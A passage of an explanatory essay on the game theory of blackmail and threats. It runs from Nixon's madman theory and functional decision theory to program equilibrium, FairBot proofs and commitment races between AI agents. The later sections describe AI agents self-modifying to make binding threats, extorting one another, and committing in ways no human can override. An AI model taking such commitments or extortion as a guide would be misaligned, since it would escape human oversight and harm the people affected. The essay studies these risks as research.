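The two studies found different behaviour when chess players played each other, and nobody has fully explained why. But Levitt and colleagues did not repeat the laboratory experiment with students, so their results don't contradict the finding that students play differently against chess players. That finding shows that labelling an opponent a chess player can change how people play, although the students may have expected chess players to be more ruthless as well as more rational. A Baron who wants to seem irrational would be trying to change his target's beliefs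 in the opposite direction, by appearing less rational.

Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola (2016), in *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games*, studied the reasoning behind such choices by having people play 16 versions of the game without feedback. Two explanations accounted for most departures from backward induction. Some people reasoned only a few steps ahead, while others made mistakes, though seldom expensive ones. Concern for the other player's payoff explained very little, as did a model in which everyone allows for a few irrational people who always pass.

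That last result is awkward for the theory of reputation, which relies on this kind of doubt. An early study of the Centipede explained its data by assuming that 5% of people always pass and that everyone knows this, but later experiments did not support the explanation. Unlike the Countess, people may respond to a frightening opponent without weighing up the opponent's possible types. Healy takes a more direct approach in *Epistemic Experiments*, asking subjects what they expect their opponents to do and whether they think those opponents are rational. Iriberri and colleagues report that Healy found that people differ greatly in both preferences and beliefs.

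### Leaders who seem mad

Some political leaders have tried to make their threats more believable by seeming irrational, a technique that Ellsberg analysed. According to his chief of staff, Richard Nixon wanted North Vietnam to believe that he might do anything to end the war, and called this his "Madman Theory". In October 1969 he secretly put American nuclear forces on alert, hoping that the Soviet Union would notice and press North Vietnam to make concessions. How Soviet leaders interpreted the alert is still unclear. A review of the debate published by Tufts University says that Nixon's attempts to seem mad won no concessions. It adds that neither Ellsberg nor Schelling recommended the strategy to American presidents or expected it to work well in the long run.

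Acharya and Grillo (2014) modelled the strategy of pretending to be mad in a dispute between two countries whose leaders may be "crazy" types that always act aggressively. If both leaders' rationality is common knowledge, the dispute always ends in peace. If there is some doubt, a rational leader may imitate a crazy one, so two rational leaders can end up fighting a limited war. Acharya and Grillo also found conditions under which the pretence benefits a leader and others under which it doesn't.

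McManus (2019), in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, carried out the first large statistical test of whether a reputation for madness helps leaders in disputes, using news reports to measure which leaders had one. Such a reputation made leaders worse at general deterrence, which means discouraging others from starting disputes. Once a crisis had begun, it was sometimes harmful too, but could help under certain conditions. McManus later corrected a coding error in a measure of military strength, and most of the conclusions stayed the same.

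These are correlations, and journalists may be more likely to call a leader mad if he is already isolated or in trouble. The measure also captures how others saw a leader, whether or not he was trying to seem mad. But McManus gave a plausible reason for the harm in a later talk. A reputation for madness makes threats more believable but promises of peace less so, especially if the reputation is very strong.

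The Countess faces the same problem when she wonders whether the Baron will keep quiet after she pays. Let *m* be the probability that he is mad. A mad Baron certainly reveals the affair if she refuses. Suppose he also reveals it with probability *k* if she pays, while a sane Baron never reveals it. As we saw earlier, paying makes sense only if it lowers the chance of revelation by at least 10 percentage points. Here it lowers that chance from *m* to *km*, so she should pay only if

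*m*(1 − *k*) ≥ 0.1

If a mad Baron always keeps his promises, she pays when she thinks there is at least a 10% chance that the Baron is mad. If a mad Baron breaks half of his promises, she pays only when she thinks the chance is at least 20%. If he breaks more than 90% of them, she never pays, even if she is certain that he is mad.

A stronger reputation for madness may also make the Baron's promises seem less reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that *k* always equals *m*. The Countess then pays only if her estimate of his madness is between about 11% and 89%. If he overdoes his performance, he gets nothing, because she expects him to ruin her whether or not she pays.

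McManus's *Four Types of Madness* (2019) adds that the effect of madness should depend on its kind. According to the Tufts review, this research suggests that leaders benefit when others think their goals, rather than their methods, are extreme, and when they seem mad about one issue rather than in general. A Baron with a fanatical sense of honour about being refused, but scrupulous in everything else, would have a high *m* and a *k* close to 0. To pass for such a man, the Baron would have to convince the Countess that he would ruin himself over a refusal and that she could trust him completely once she had paid.

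## Can a rational agent defeat blackmail by a policy of never paying?

So far the Countess has decided what to do after a threat arrives. She might do better to settle beforehand on a policy of never paying. A Baron who knows this has no reason to threaten her. But if he threatens her anyway and means it, she loses 100 by keeping to her policy and only 10 by dropping it.

The standard of rationality used so far requires the Countess to drop her policy as soon as it fails. Several philosophers and decision theorists think this standard is wrong. They first argued about it from the threatener's side, in debates over nuclear deterrence.

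### Intending to do what you would rather not do

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagined a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. Leaks or spies would probably expose a bluff. If the attack came, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people. Kavka argued that it would be right to form the intention, since this would very likely prevent the attack without harming anyone, but wrong to carry it out. He added that a rational and morally good leader couldn't form it. A person can rationally intend an act only if moved by reasons to do it, and this leader has reasons to form the intention but none to retaliate.

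Kavka later invented a puzzle that has the same structure but doesn't involve war. A rich man will pay you a million dollars tonight if, at midnight, you sincerely intend to drink a toxin tomorrow morning. The toxin will make you ill for a day, but you don't have to drink it to keep the money. By morning you will have no reason to drink it, and if you know this in advance, it is hard to see how you could form the intention.

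The philosopher David Gauthier thought you should drink the toxin. As MacIntosh (1991) explains in *Retaliation Rationalized*, Gauthier argued that if having an intention serves you best, it is rational to have it and then to act on it. On this view, a Baron who had good reason to adopt a sincere threat would be rational to carry it out after a refusal, even though doing so would ruin him.

David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, rejected this step. He thought that forming an intention and carrying it out are two acts, done at different times with different consequences, so we should judge each on its own merits. It can be rational to commit yourself to doing something irrational. (Lewis also thought that the paradox had nothing to do with the nuclear deterrence that the United States actually practised.)

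Gauthier later gave up part of his claim. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he proposed that it is rational to keep a commitment only if keeping it leaves you better off than if you had never made it. Keeping a promise often passes this test. In Hume's story of the two farmers, a farmer who gets his neighbour's help by promising to return it, and then does return it, is still better off than if they had both worked alone. Carrying out a threat that has failed normally doesn't pass. The Baron gets −100 if he reveals the affair, but would have had 0 if he had never threatened, so it is irrational for him to reveal it. If he knows this, he can't sincerely threaten to.

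Gauthier made an exception for policies. Suppose the Baron threatens twenty people in turn. Nineteen pay him 10 each, and the last refuses. If he carries out his threat, he ends up with 90, compared with 0 if he had never adopted a policy of making threats. By Gauthier's test he should carry it out, even though he has nobody left to threaten. Backward induction gives the opposite answer, as it does for the last town in the chain-store game. If only nine people had paid, carrying out the threat would leave him with −10, so by Gauthier's test he should give up. Gauthier called a threat "apocalyptic" if carrying it out would bring disaster on the threatener. He concluded that no rational policy could include such a threat if carrying it out would lose more than the policy had gained or could be expected to gain.

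He also suggested that a policy of resistance may be the rational response to a threatener, but he did not develop the idea. His test gives the Countess an answer similar to the Baron's. If a threat reaches her despite her policy, she should refuse only if the policy has spared her, or will spare her, more than nine other payments, as when she was building a reputation.

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, gives a more extreme case. Two people are on a desert island, and each can see what the other is disposed to do. One keeps threatening to explode a bomb, hoping to enslave the other, who protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Parfit reports that Gauthier once accepted that withholding the coconut and dying would be rational, but later revised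 his view.

### The Baron's four tactics

The post that gave us the Baron and the Countess, *The Blackmail Equation*, treats both of them as decision procedures that can examine each other. It presents a model by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and decision theory. The Baron chooses a tactic, which is the post's word for a strategy. Because he can also reveal the affair after she pays, he has four:

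| Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she refuses | Her best reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anti-blackmail** | He reveals: (−90, −110) | He stays silent: (0, 0) | Refuse | (0, 0) |
| **Blabbermouth** | He reveals: (−90, −110) | He reveals: (−100, −100) | Refuse | (−100, −100) |
| **Not-a-word** | He stays silent: (10, −10) | He stays silent: (0, 0) | Refuse | (0, 0) |
| **Blackmail** | He stays silent: (10, −10) | He reveals: (−100, −100) | Pay | (10, −10) |

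The Countess has only two tactics, to pay or not to pay. In principle, she and the Baron each have to work out what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects, and so on without end. The Baron avoids this regress by assuming, for each tactic he considers, that she will know he has chosen it and will make her best reply. Only the blackmail tactic gets him more than 0, so he adopts it, and she pays.

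The Baron wins because the Countess treats his tactic as a fact she can't influence, and he knows this. Yudkowsky called the Baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". Two people can't have this advantage over each other, because each would have to treat the other's tactic as fixed while adjusting their own to it. But a third person can have it over the Baron. In the post's example, the Countess has a brother, an archduke, who will shoot the Baron if he adopts either the blackmail tactic or the blabbermouth tactic. If the Baron treats the archduke's threat as fixed, he leaves the Countess alone.

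Readers of the post asked why the Countess should be the one who adapts. If her refusal is fixed, the Baron gets −100 from the blackmail and blabbermouth tactics and 0 from the other two, so he keeps quiet. One reader answered that whoever commits first wins. Another replied that "first" means little here, because what a person would do in a given situation is part of her strategy whether or not she has announced it. A third proposed that whenever you wish you had committed earlier to doing something, you should just do it.

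Yudkowsky commented that the model describes a Countess built in a particular way, and that nothing prevents her from refusing whatever the Baron does. The post's author agreed that the Baron could blackmail her because she was built this way. In a footnote, he had already called the argument as presented "a lie", which he used because the true version would be tedious to spell out. In the true version, for example, the Countess can imagine the Baron choosing differently, as long as they both know that this will never affect her decision.

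The Baron therefore wins in this model if she adapts to him, but the model doesn't explain why she should. If neither adapts, they both get −100. The next section discusses this danger, which is most serious for programs that can read each other.

### Choosing an act or choosing a rule

Yudkowsky and others then looked for a theory of rational choice under which the Countess should refuse. Under causal decision theory, the most popular theory among philosophers, a person should choose the act with the best effects. Under evidential decision theory, she should choose the act that would be the best news about the world. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed a third theory, in which a person treats her decision as the output of a fixed procedure and asks which output would have the best results.

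The theories disagree when somebody has predicted the decision. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000 in an open box. She has also put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing in it if she predicted that you would take both. Causal decision theory says to take both, because your choice can't change what is already in the boxes, but if you do, you usually get only $1,000.

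An agent following functional decision theory takes only the closed box. Yudkowsky and Soares compare you and the predictor to two calculators working on the same sum. If one shows 7,336 as the answer to 6,288 + 1,048, you can expect the other to show it too, even if they aren't connected. In the same way, the predictor's model of you should produce the same answer as you do. You can therefore expect $990,000 on average if your procedure leads you to take one box and $11,000 if it leads you to take both.

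This theory is related to an older one, updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A person who follows Dai's theory picks the policy that would have looked best before she learned anything about her present situation, and keeps to it afterwards. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describe functional decision theory as a generalisation of Dai's.

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the three theories to a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both her and her victim. She has written a program that can publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once she starts the program, she can't stop it, and it will publish the information unless the victim sends her $1,000. She is a perfect predictor, and she starts the program only if she foresees that the victim will pay.

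A victim who follows causal decision theory compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and pays. One who follows evidential decision theory also pays, because once she has read the demand, refusing is evidence that she will lose $1,000,000. The blackmailer foresees this in both cases and starts the program. A victim who follows functional decision theory asks what would happen if her decision procedure led her to refuse such demands. The blackmailer would have foreseen that too, and would never have started the program. Refusing such demands therefore costs her nothing, while paying them costs her $1,000. She would refuse, so the blackmailer never makes the demand.

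The result is much more sensitive to prediction errors than it looks. Suppose the blackmailer is right 99% of the time about both kinds of victim. She starts the program against 99% of those who would pay, so payers lose $990 on average. She mistakenly starts it against 1% of those who would refuse, so refusers lose $10,000 on average. At that accuracy, functional decision theory itself recommends paying, and it recommends refusing only if the blackmailer is right more than about 99.9% of the time. The Countess has more to gain from refusing relative to what she would lose, so for her the figure is about 91%.

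### The letter has already come

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In one of his examples, you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. You are certain that nothing like this will happen to you again, so refusing would not discourage other blackmailers. According to functional decision theory, you should still refuse, because people who don't pay are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz says that you should obviously pay, since you are already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be.

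Some defenders reply that Schwarz has described an impossible situation, since a perfect predictor would never have threatened you. Schwarz answers that his blackmailer is extremely reliable but makes occasional mistakes. Another reply is that, even with occasional mistakes, people disposed to refuse lose far less on average. In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, an online exchange about a similar case, the blackmailer has a one-in-a-googol chance (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros) of mistakenly threatening someone who would refuse. Someone disposed to pay will almost certainly lose $1, while someone disposed to refuse has a one-in-a-googol chance of losing $1,000,000.

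An odder reply is that you can't be sure the letter is real. To predict what you will do, the blackmailer has to imagine you receiving it, so you first make your decision in his head, and you may be the person he is imagining. If the imagined you refuses, he will almost certainly not send the letter. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he decides could make him imaginary.

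Schwarz also makes the more technical objection that functional decision theory requires agents to reason from impossible assumptions, and that we have no good account of how to do this. If the theory in fact recommends refusing, then to evaluate paying, the Countess has to imagine that it recommends paying, which is like imagining that a sum has a different answer. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false equation. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that how to reason from such assumptions is an open problem for their theory.

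Much of the disagreement about blackmail is over what to measure. Once a blackmail letter has arrived, a person who pays does far better than one who refuses. Schwarz accepts that, across a whole population, selfish people who follow functional decision theory often do better than those who follow causal decision theory, because fewer blackmailers approach them. But he thinks the theory of rational choice should be judged by how people do in the situations they actually face, and that the population measure is for deciding what an engineer should build. Lewis could have said the same about the Countess: it may be rational for her to become a person who refuses to pay, but irrational for her to refuse.

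Schwarz also suggests that giving someone pride is an easier way to make her resist blackmail. If avoiding the shame of giving in were worth more than 90 to the Countess, her pride would protect her in the same way as a fine of that size for paying blackmail. She would then refuse by the ordinary standard of choosing the act with the best consequences. The Baron would have to know about her pride, just as he would have to know about her policy.

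### When refusing stops paying

The Countess loses ten times as much by refusing a genuine threat as by paying. So whoever is right about rationality, her policy is better on average only if it prevents more than 90% of the genuine threats she would otherwise receive.

A policy of never paying can't defeat blackmail if the Baron has no idea what the victim would do. A defender of refusing accepts this limit in a LessWrong discussion, *Quantum suicide decision theory and the multiverse*. Refusing makes sense only if the threat depends on a prediction of what the victim will do.

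Suppose also that a share *s* of Barons threaten everyone, whatever they predict, and always carry out their threats. The rest predict perfectly whether a target will pay, and bind themselves to a threat only if she will. If the Countess's policy is to pay, every Baron threatens her and she loses 10. If her policy is to refuse, only the first group threatens her and she loses 100*s* on average, so refusing is better if *s* is below 10%.

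This equals her critical probability, but here every threat is genuine, and the 10% is the share of Barons who would threaten her even if they knew she would refuse.

If the calculating Barons sometimes misjudge her, she can afford fewer undeterrable ones. Let *e* be their error rate, whether she is a payer or a refuser. Refusing is then better only if *s* is below (1 − 11*e*)/(10 − 11*e*):

| How often calculating Barons misjudge her | Share of undeterrable Barons at which refusing stops paying |
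|---|---|
| Never | 10% |
| 1% of the time | 9.0% |
| 5% of the time | 4.8% |
| 9.1% of the time | 0% |

Suppose that 5 of 100 Barons are undeterrable and the others wrongly predict the Countess's response 1% of the time. She loses about 6 on average if her policy is to refuse and 9.9 if it is to pay, so refusing is the better policy. But about 84% of the threats she receives as a refuser come from undeterrable Barons. When a threat arrives, she can therefore be fairly sure that her policy had no chance of preventing it and that refusing will cost her 90 more than paying. Defenders of the policy answer that if she were someone who gave in at this point, about 94 of the other Barons would also have threatened her.

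The Countess would do better still to pay the undeterrable Barons and refuse the rest. But if the calculating Barons learned of this, they would try to become undeterrable. One reader of *The Blackmail Equation* proposed that the Countess give in to people who would blackmail her even if she were certain to refuse, unless they had made themselves that way because she gives in to such people. To follow this policy, she would have to know each Baron's character and how he came by it.

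### Telling threats from offers

A Countess who refused every demand could never buy anything. In the discussion of *The Blackmail Equation*, Yudkowsky suggested that a rational agent should "respond to offers, not to threats". Another participant pointed out that nobody yet knew how to design a procedure that did this reliably. Part of the difficulty is defining what counts as a threat.

The simplest definition of a threat compares the target's options with what would happen if the other person did nothing. The Baron's letter is a threat because it leaves the Countess to choose between −10 and −100, when she would have had 0 without it. A shopkeeper who offers to sell her a hat gives her a new option and takes nothing away. But if a man will rescue her drowning child only if she pays him $1,000, this definition counts his demand as an offer, because the child would drown if he did nothing.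 Most people would call it extortion, because they think he ought to save the child anyway. We could instead compare her options with what would happen if he did what he *ought* to do, but then she can't recognise a threat until she has settled what people owe each other. People may disagree about that, as when striking firefighters and the city each accuse the other of holding the public to ransom.

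Gauthier's definition of a threat depends on the threatener's interests. In the cases he discusses, a threat commits someone to an act that would hurt both sides. But suppose the scandal wouldn't harm the Baron, a newspaper will pay him 1 for the story, and he asks the Countess for 90 to keep quiet. He would gain by publishing, so this isn't a threat in Gauthier's sense, but it looks very much like blackmail.

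The demand seems to contain both an offer and a threat. Publishing is worth only 1 to the Baron and would cost her 100, so they both gain if she pays him anything in between. This is the offer, and she would be foolish to refuse all such deals. The threat is that if he doesn't get 90, he will turn down even 50 and take 1 from the newspaper, leaving them both worse off. If they split the gain equally, she would pay 50.5. With a policy of paying at most that much, she would accept the offer and resist the threat, though she would need a view about what a fair split is.

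We might instead define a threat as something a person does only to change what somebody else will do, and which would otherwise waste his time or money. This definition covers the Baron's visit to the lawyer, but also a great deal of ordinary business. If the Countess owns one of a pair of paintings, it covers the Baron buying the other only because he hopes to sell it to her at a profit. It also covers any seller who turns away a customer for offering a penny less than the asking price.

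A more promising test is what the other person would have done if he had been certain that she would refuse. The original Baron would have left her alone, so his demand is a threat. The Baron with a newspaper contract would have published, so some payment to him is a fair exchange. The man by the lake is making a threat if he would have saved the child for nothing, and an offer if he would have walked on. This test fits the purpose of her policy, because refusing can protect her only from people who would hold back if they were sure she would refuse.

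The test also gives people a reason to change what they would have done. Suppose the original Baron, whom the scandal would ruin, sells the letters for 5 to a rival of the Countess who would enjoy publishing them. The rival asks the Countess for 10. The rival would publish if she expected a refusal, so by this test her demand is an offer, and the Countess should pay. But the Baron sold the letters only because he expected the Countess to pay. He would have kept them if he had foreseen that she would refuse even her rival, because he would have expected to gain 5 and lose 100. To protect herself, the Countess has to apply the test to everyone whose choices led to the demand, not just the person who makes it.

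## What changes when the bargainers are programs that can inspect each other?

A policy of never paying protects the Countess only if the Baron can predict it, and people are hard to predict. If the two of them leave their decisions to computer programs that can read each other's code before choosing, much less is left to guesswork.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, analysed games in which each player submits a program, and a shared computer shows each program the other's text and then runs both. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player would gain by submitting a different one.

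The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version that the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld uses in Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), each of two players either takes $1 or gives the other $3. Taking is better for each of them whatever the other does, so both take and get $1, although they would get $3 each if both gave. Now suppose that both hand in this program:

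- if the other program is identical to this one, give
- otherwise, take

Both programs give, so each player gets $3. If a player switches to any other program, the other player's program takes, and he gets at most $1. Two selfish players can therefore cooperate in a single game without trusting each other.

### Knowing what a program will do

If the Countess's program could read the Baron's code, she would know what happens if she refuses, without having to work out whether he is sane, proud or bankrupt. If his program publishes the letters after a refusal, it doesn't matter whether he wrote it out of madness or as a calculated attempt to frighten her. His rages would no longer make the threat more credible, because they don't change the code.

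A player's threat doesn't have to be credible in the strict sense either. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the program punishes any program that differs from it by taking $1, which a selfish player would want to do anyway. But Tennenholtz proved a more general result, in which the punishment may also hurt the punisher. A feasible outcome is the result of some program equilibrium if it gives every player at least as much as he could get when all the others try to keep his payoff as low as possible. All the players submit the same program, which lists an action for each of them and a punishment for anyone whose program differs.

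In the blackmail game, the Countess can guarantee herself at least −10 by paying, and the Baron can guarantee himself at least 0 by staying silent. Every average payment from 0 to 10 is therefore possible in some program equilibrium. In the Baron's best equilibrium, his program reveals the affair unless the Countess's program is one that pays. In the Countess's best equilibrium, her program refuses to pay and his stays silent.

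Some equilibria are wasteful. Suppose her program pays half the time and his reveals the scandal after 10% of refusals, so it breaks one time in twenty. He gets 0 on average and she loses 10, but neither can do better by switching programs, because the other's program would punish the switch.

The Prisoner's Dilemma has lopsided equilibria too. In Oesterheld's example, one player's program always gives, while the other's gives only 60% of the time. The generous player averages $1.80 and the other $3.40. The generous player accepts this because any other program would earn him at most $1.

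Reading a program's code shows what it will do, but not which programs the players will choose to write. *Evaluation as a cooperation enabling tool*, a forum post on testing AI systems, treats that earlier choice as the real game. Someone who can examine an AI still can't see its builder's strategic reasoning.

### Cooperation by proof

If one player adds a space to the copy-matching program, or writes its two rules in the opposite order, the programs no longer match and both take. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents programs that respond to what the other program does rather than how it is written. One of them, FairBot, searches for a proof, from standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will give. It gives if it finds one and takes if it doesn't.

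It isn't obvious what happens when two FairBots meet, because each seems to be waiting for the other. If each ran the other's code to see what it did, the calculation would never end. Proofs avoid this problem because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. It says that if the axioms prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true", they also prove *P* itself. Let *P* be the statement that both FairBots give:

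1. If *P* has a proof, each FairBot can find a proof that the other gives.
2. Both FairBots then give, because their code tells them to, so *P* is true.
3. The first two steps follow from the code alone, so the axioms prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove *P*. Both programs find a proof, and both give.

This works even if the two programs use different programming languages. According to Oesterheld, Andrew Critch later showed that it also works for programs that give up after checking all proofs of a certain length, if that length is great enough.

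FairBot never gives to a program that takes from it, as long as the axioms prove only true statements. But it does give to a program that gives to everyone, so it gets $3 when it could have taken and gotten $4. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which gives only if it can also prove that the other program would take from a program that always takes. PrudentBot takes from the program that gives to everyone, but it still cooperates with FairBot and its own copy.

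The four steps never use the fact that giving is good for both players. As Oesterheld points out, two programs that each take if they can prove that the other takes will both take. The same logic can produce blackmail. Suppose the Baron's program commits to revealing the affair after a refusal if it can prove that the Countess's program will pay, and otherwise stays silent. Her program pays if it can prove that his has made this commitment, and otherwise refuses. Both programs look cautious, but the argument works as before if *P* is "he commits and she pays", and she loses 10.

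She can avoid this by handing in a program that refuses to pay no matter what it reads. His program then can't prove that she will pay, so it stays silent. But he could also hand in a rigid program, one that reveals after any refusal. If both programs are rigid, hers refuses and his reveals, which is disastrous for both of them.

Such interactions are hard to predict intuitively. Critch, Dennis and Russell (*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, 2022) give examples of programs that cooperate when one would expect them to defect. They apply the same ideas to human institutions, since one company can read another's bylaws. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, 2026) have since checked proofs about such programs in the computer language Lean.

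Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that have only partial information about each other, such as which family of models the other belongs to. These cases fall between the ordinary game, in which the programs learn nothing about each other, and Tennenholtz's, in which they learn everything. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium.

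### Simulating the other side

A program may be too complicated to prove things about but still easy to run in a test. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other and learn exactly what it will do.

In the main example, Alice has $100,000 and is deciding whether to let an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI is honest, she and Bobble make a profit of $50,000 and split it. If it cheats, Bobble takes the whole $150,000. Alice expects to be cheated, so she declines.

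Suppose Alice can spend $7,000 to simulate the AI first. In one equilibrium, Bobble makes the AI cheat 7% of the time, while Alice simulates it five times out of six and otherwise trusts it without simulating it. She gains $16,250 on average whether or not she simulates, and Bobble gains $25,000. Alice can't simulate every time in equilibrium, because if she did, Bobble would never have the AI cheat and she would be wasting her $7,000.

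Kovařík and colleagues prove that, apart from certain games with ties, cheap simulation can make both players better off whenever the only obstacle is a lack of trust in the simulated player, but in blackmail the obstacle is different. If somebody pays the simulator to simulate, she always does so and then makes her best reply. This gives the simulated player the advantage of committing first.

In blackmail, the advantage goes to the player whose program the other side reads. Suppose the Countess receives a small payment for simulating the Baron's program. He knows she will simulate it, so he writes a program that reveals the secret if she refuses, and she pays. The equilibrium in which she refuses no longer exists. If he simulates her program instead, she writes one that refuses, and his best reply is silence.

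Kovařík and colleagues find the same pattern in Chicken and in a related threat game, where subsidised simulation removes the simulator's favourite equilibrium. But they assume that a simulator never carries out a threat against his own interest, so their model doesn't cover a Baron who simulates his targets and then punishes those who refuse.

Both players can lose when cooperation depends on a secret. In another of their examples, one person invites another to start a business, and the second would keep her profits in an account behind a four-letter password. A partner who could simulate her could learn the password and steal the money. She foresees this and declines, so neither earns anything.

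The benefits of simulation also depend on what it can predict. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows that simulation may no longer help both players if it reveals only the probabilities of the other player's actions. Suppose Alice can simulate the AI for free but learns only how often it is honest. Bobble could make the AI honest slightly more than 80% of the time. Alice would then do better by trusting it, but only slightly, while Bobble would make almost $50,000.

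Agents may also cooperate because they can't tell whether they are in a simulation. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), the players simulate their own game, and the simulated players may run further simulations. Players gain from defecting only in the real game, and each player is overwhelmingly likely to be simulated, so both can cooperate in equilibrium.

### The race to commit

Agents that can make binding promises can usually make binding threats too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that giving AI agents ways to commit themselves could therefore make extortion easier. Doing so could also encourage people to hand over control, because a commitment may be credible only if no human can override it.

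The players in Tennenholtz's model choose their programs at the same time. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) asks what happens if each can gain by fixing its program before the other does. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them cowards because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough to stop them, and bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating.

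If the Baron knows that the Countess is such an agent, he only has to commit before she does. She will then pay, even though he made the threat to exploit her. She can avoid this only if he learns of her own commitment first. The outcome depends on which of them has to take the other's commitment as given, and that need not be the one who acts later in time.

Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it has thought carefully, and two hasty commitments may conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that modify themselves to punish bullying heavily but define bullying differently. One counts a demand as bullying if it exceeds the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other's threshold is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When the two meet years later, they end up at war.

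Two reasonable standards of fairness can clash. For example, if two AIs have to divide 100 units of computing power, and the first can use all 100 but the second can use only 50, Nash's solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first 67 and the second 33, two thirds of what each could have used. If the first AI insists on its Kalai–Smorodinsky share and the second on its Nash share, they demand 117 units in total, and each regards the other as a bully. If they swapped standards, they would demand only 83, leaving 17 unclaimed.

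One objection is that people seldom fight over threats, so AIs may not either. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could make a lifelong commitment just by changing its code, that others could verify the commitment more easily, and that some AIs would be hard to retaliate against. He adds that people do threaten and fight, especially where no authority keeps order. He isn't certain that the problem is serious, but thinks it deserves much more attention than it has received.

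### Could capable agents avoid the race?

A 2025 LessWrong post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argues that a superintelligent AI can take as long as it likes to choose a commitment, provided it refuses to look at the other side's until it has finished. Threats can't pressure it in the meantime because it doesn't know about them.

Both sides then commit blindly and may demand too much, so the post adds a graduated penalty. Suppose each side demands 51% of a pie. Each destroys anything the other takes beyond 49%, and then another half a point for every point its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, a small loss. Without the second part of the penalty, a side could demand 70% at no risk, hoping to meet someone who asks for only 30%.

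The penalty grows quickly as the demands become less compatible. If both sides demanded 60%, the same rule would leave them with 20% each. The two AIs with different fairness standards would get 33% and 17%, so half of the computing power would be lost.

Within days the post's author reported a "potentially fatal flaw". A patient agent might add an exception to its policy and give in to anyone who had become rigid without foreseeing that exception. This would spare it some pointless fights and couldn't encourage anyone who didn't foresee it, but hasty agents would then win after all. The author still thought the graduated penalty might stop small clashes from turning into disasters.

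Another reply is that advanced agents will be updateless, meaning they will follow the policy that looked best before they knew their situation. Such an agent can prepare for every contingency, including threats from agents that committed early. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, accepts that this prevents commitments that overlook basic contingencies. But each side would gain by making its decision depend less on the other's, because an agent that adapts to others invites high demands. If both sides do this, their demands may be incompatible.

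Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that updateless agents may do worse than others in complicated environments, because they can get trapped in their initial beliefs and fail to coordinate. Suppose the Countess commits to refusing, whatever she later learns, because she thinks 2% of Barons are undeterrable. If the true figure is 30%, she loses at least 30 on average instead of the 10 she would lose by paying. Soto also questions Eliezer Yudkowsky's expectation that superintelligent agents will be clever enough to coordinate on good outcomes.

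Making commitments provisional for a fixed period might also help. The Baron and the Countess would register their commitments on Monday, see each other's during the week, and confirm or withdraw them on Friday. This could prevent accidents, but either of them might make a binding commitment outside the scheme on Sunday, and they could race to be the first to make Friday's decision irrevocable. DiGiovanni considers existing proposals for handling incompatible demands promising but thinks they face problems with incentives and credibility.

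He expects that capable agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but he objects to treating this as certain just because conflict is wasteful. Two agents may both decide that conflict is worth risking if each thinks the other will probably give in.

### Bargaining before the bargaining starts

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) presents a model that drops several of Tennenholtz's assumptions. The model divides an interaction between two AIs into two phases. The second phase begins as soon as each AI knows the single program to which the other has committed.

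Each program reports its demands and what it will do if the talks fail, such as walking away or starting a conflict. These choices can depend on the other program. In DiGiovanni's example, a program demands the whole resource if it can prove that the other would eventually accept. Otherwise it accepts no less than half, and it fights if they disagree. It would take everything from a program that accepts any offer, and it could split the resource equally with its own copy. It would fight a program that insisted on 70%.

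Before that moment, each agent decides what to commit to and when. It can make a partial commitment before choosing a whole program, for example never to accept less than half, or to let a successor with a particular decision theory make its remaining choices. This lets it rule out some concessions early and postpone other decisions until it has learned more or can make more sophisticated commitments.

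An agent can also control whether and when it learns about the other's commitments. Suppose the Countess wants to use a careful program but can't yet make it credible. The Baron might commit to a high demand in the meantime, but only if he expects this to influence her. She can show him that it won't by blocking information about his commitments until her program is ready. This is the old defence of refusing to open letters, and it is dangerous if the Baron does the same.

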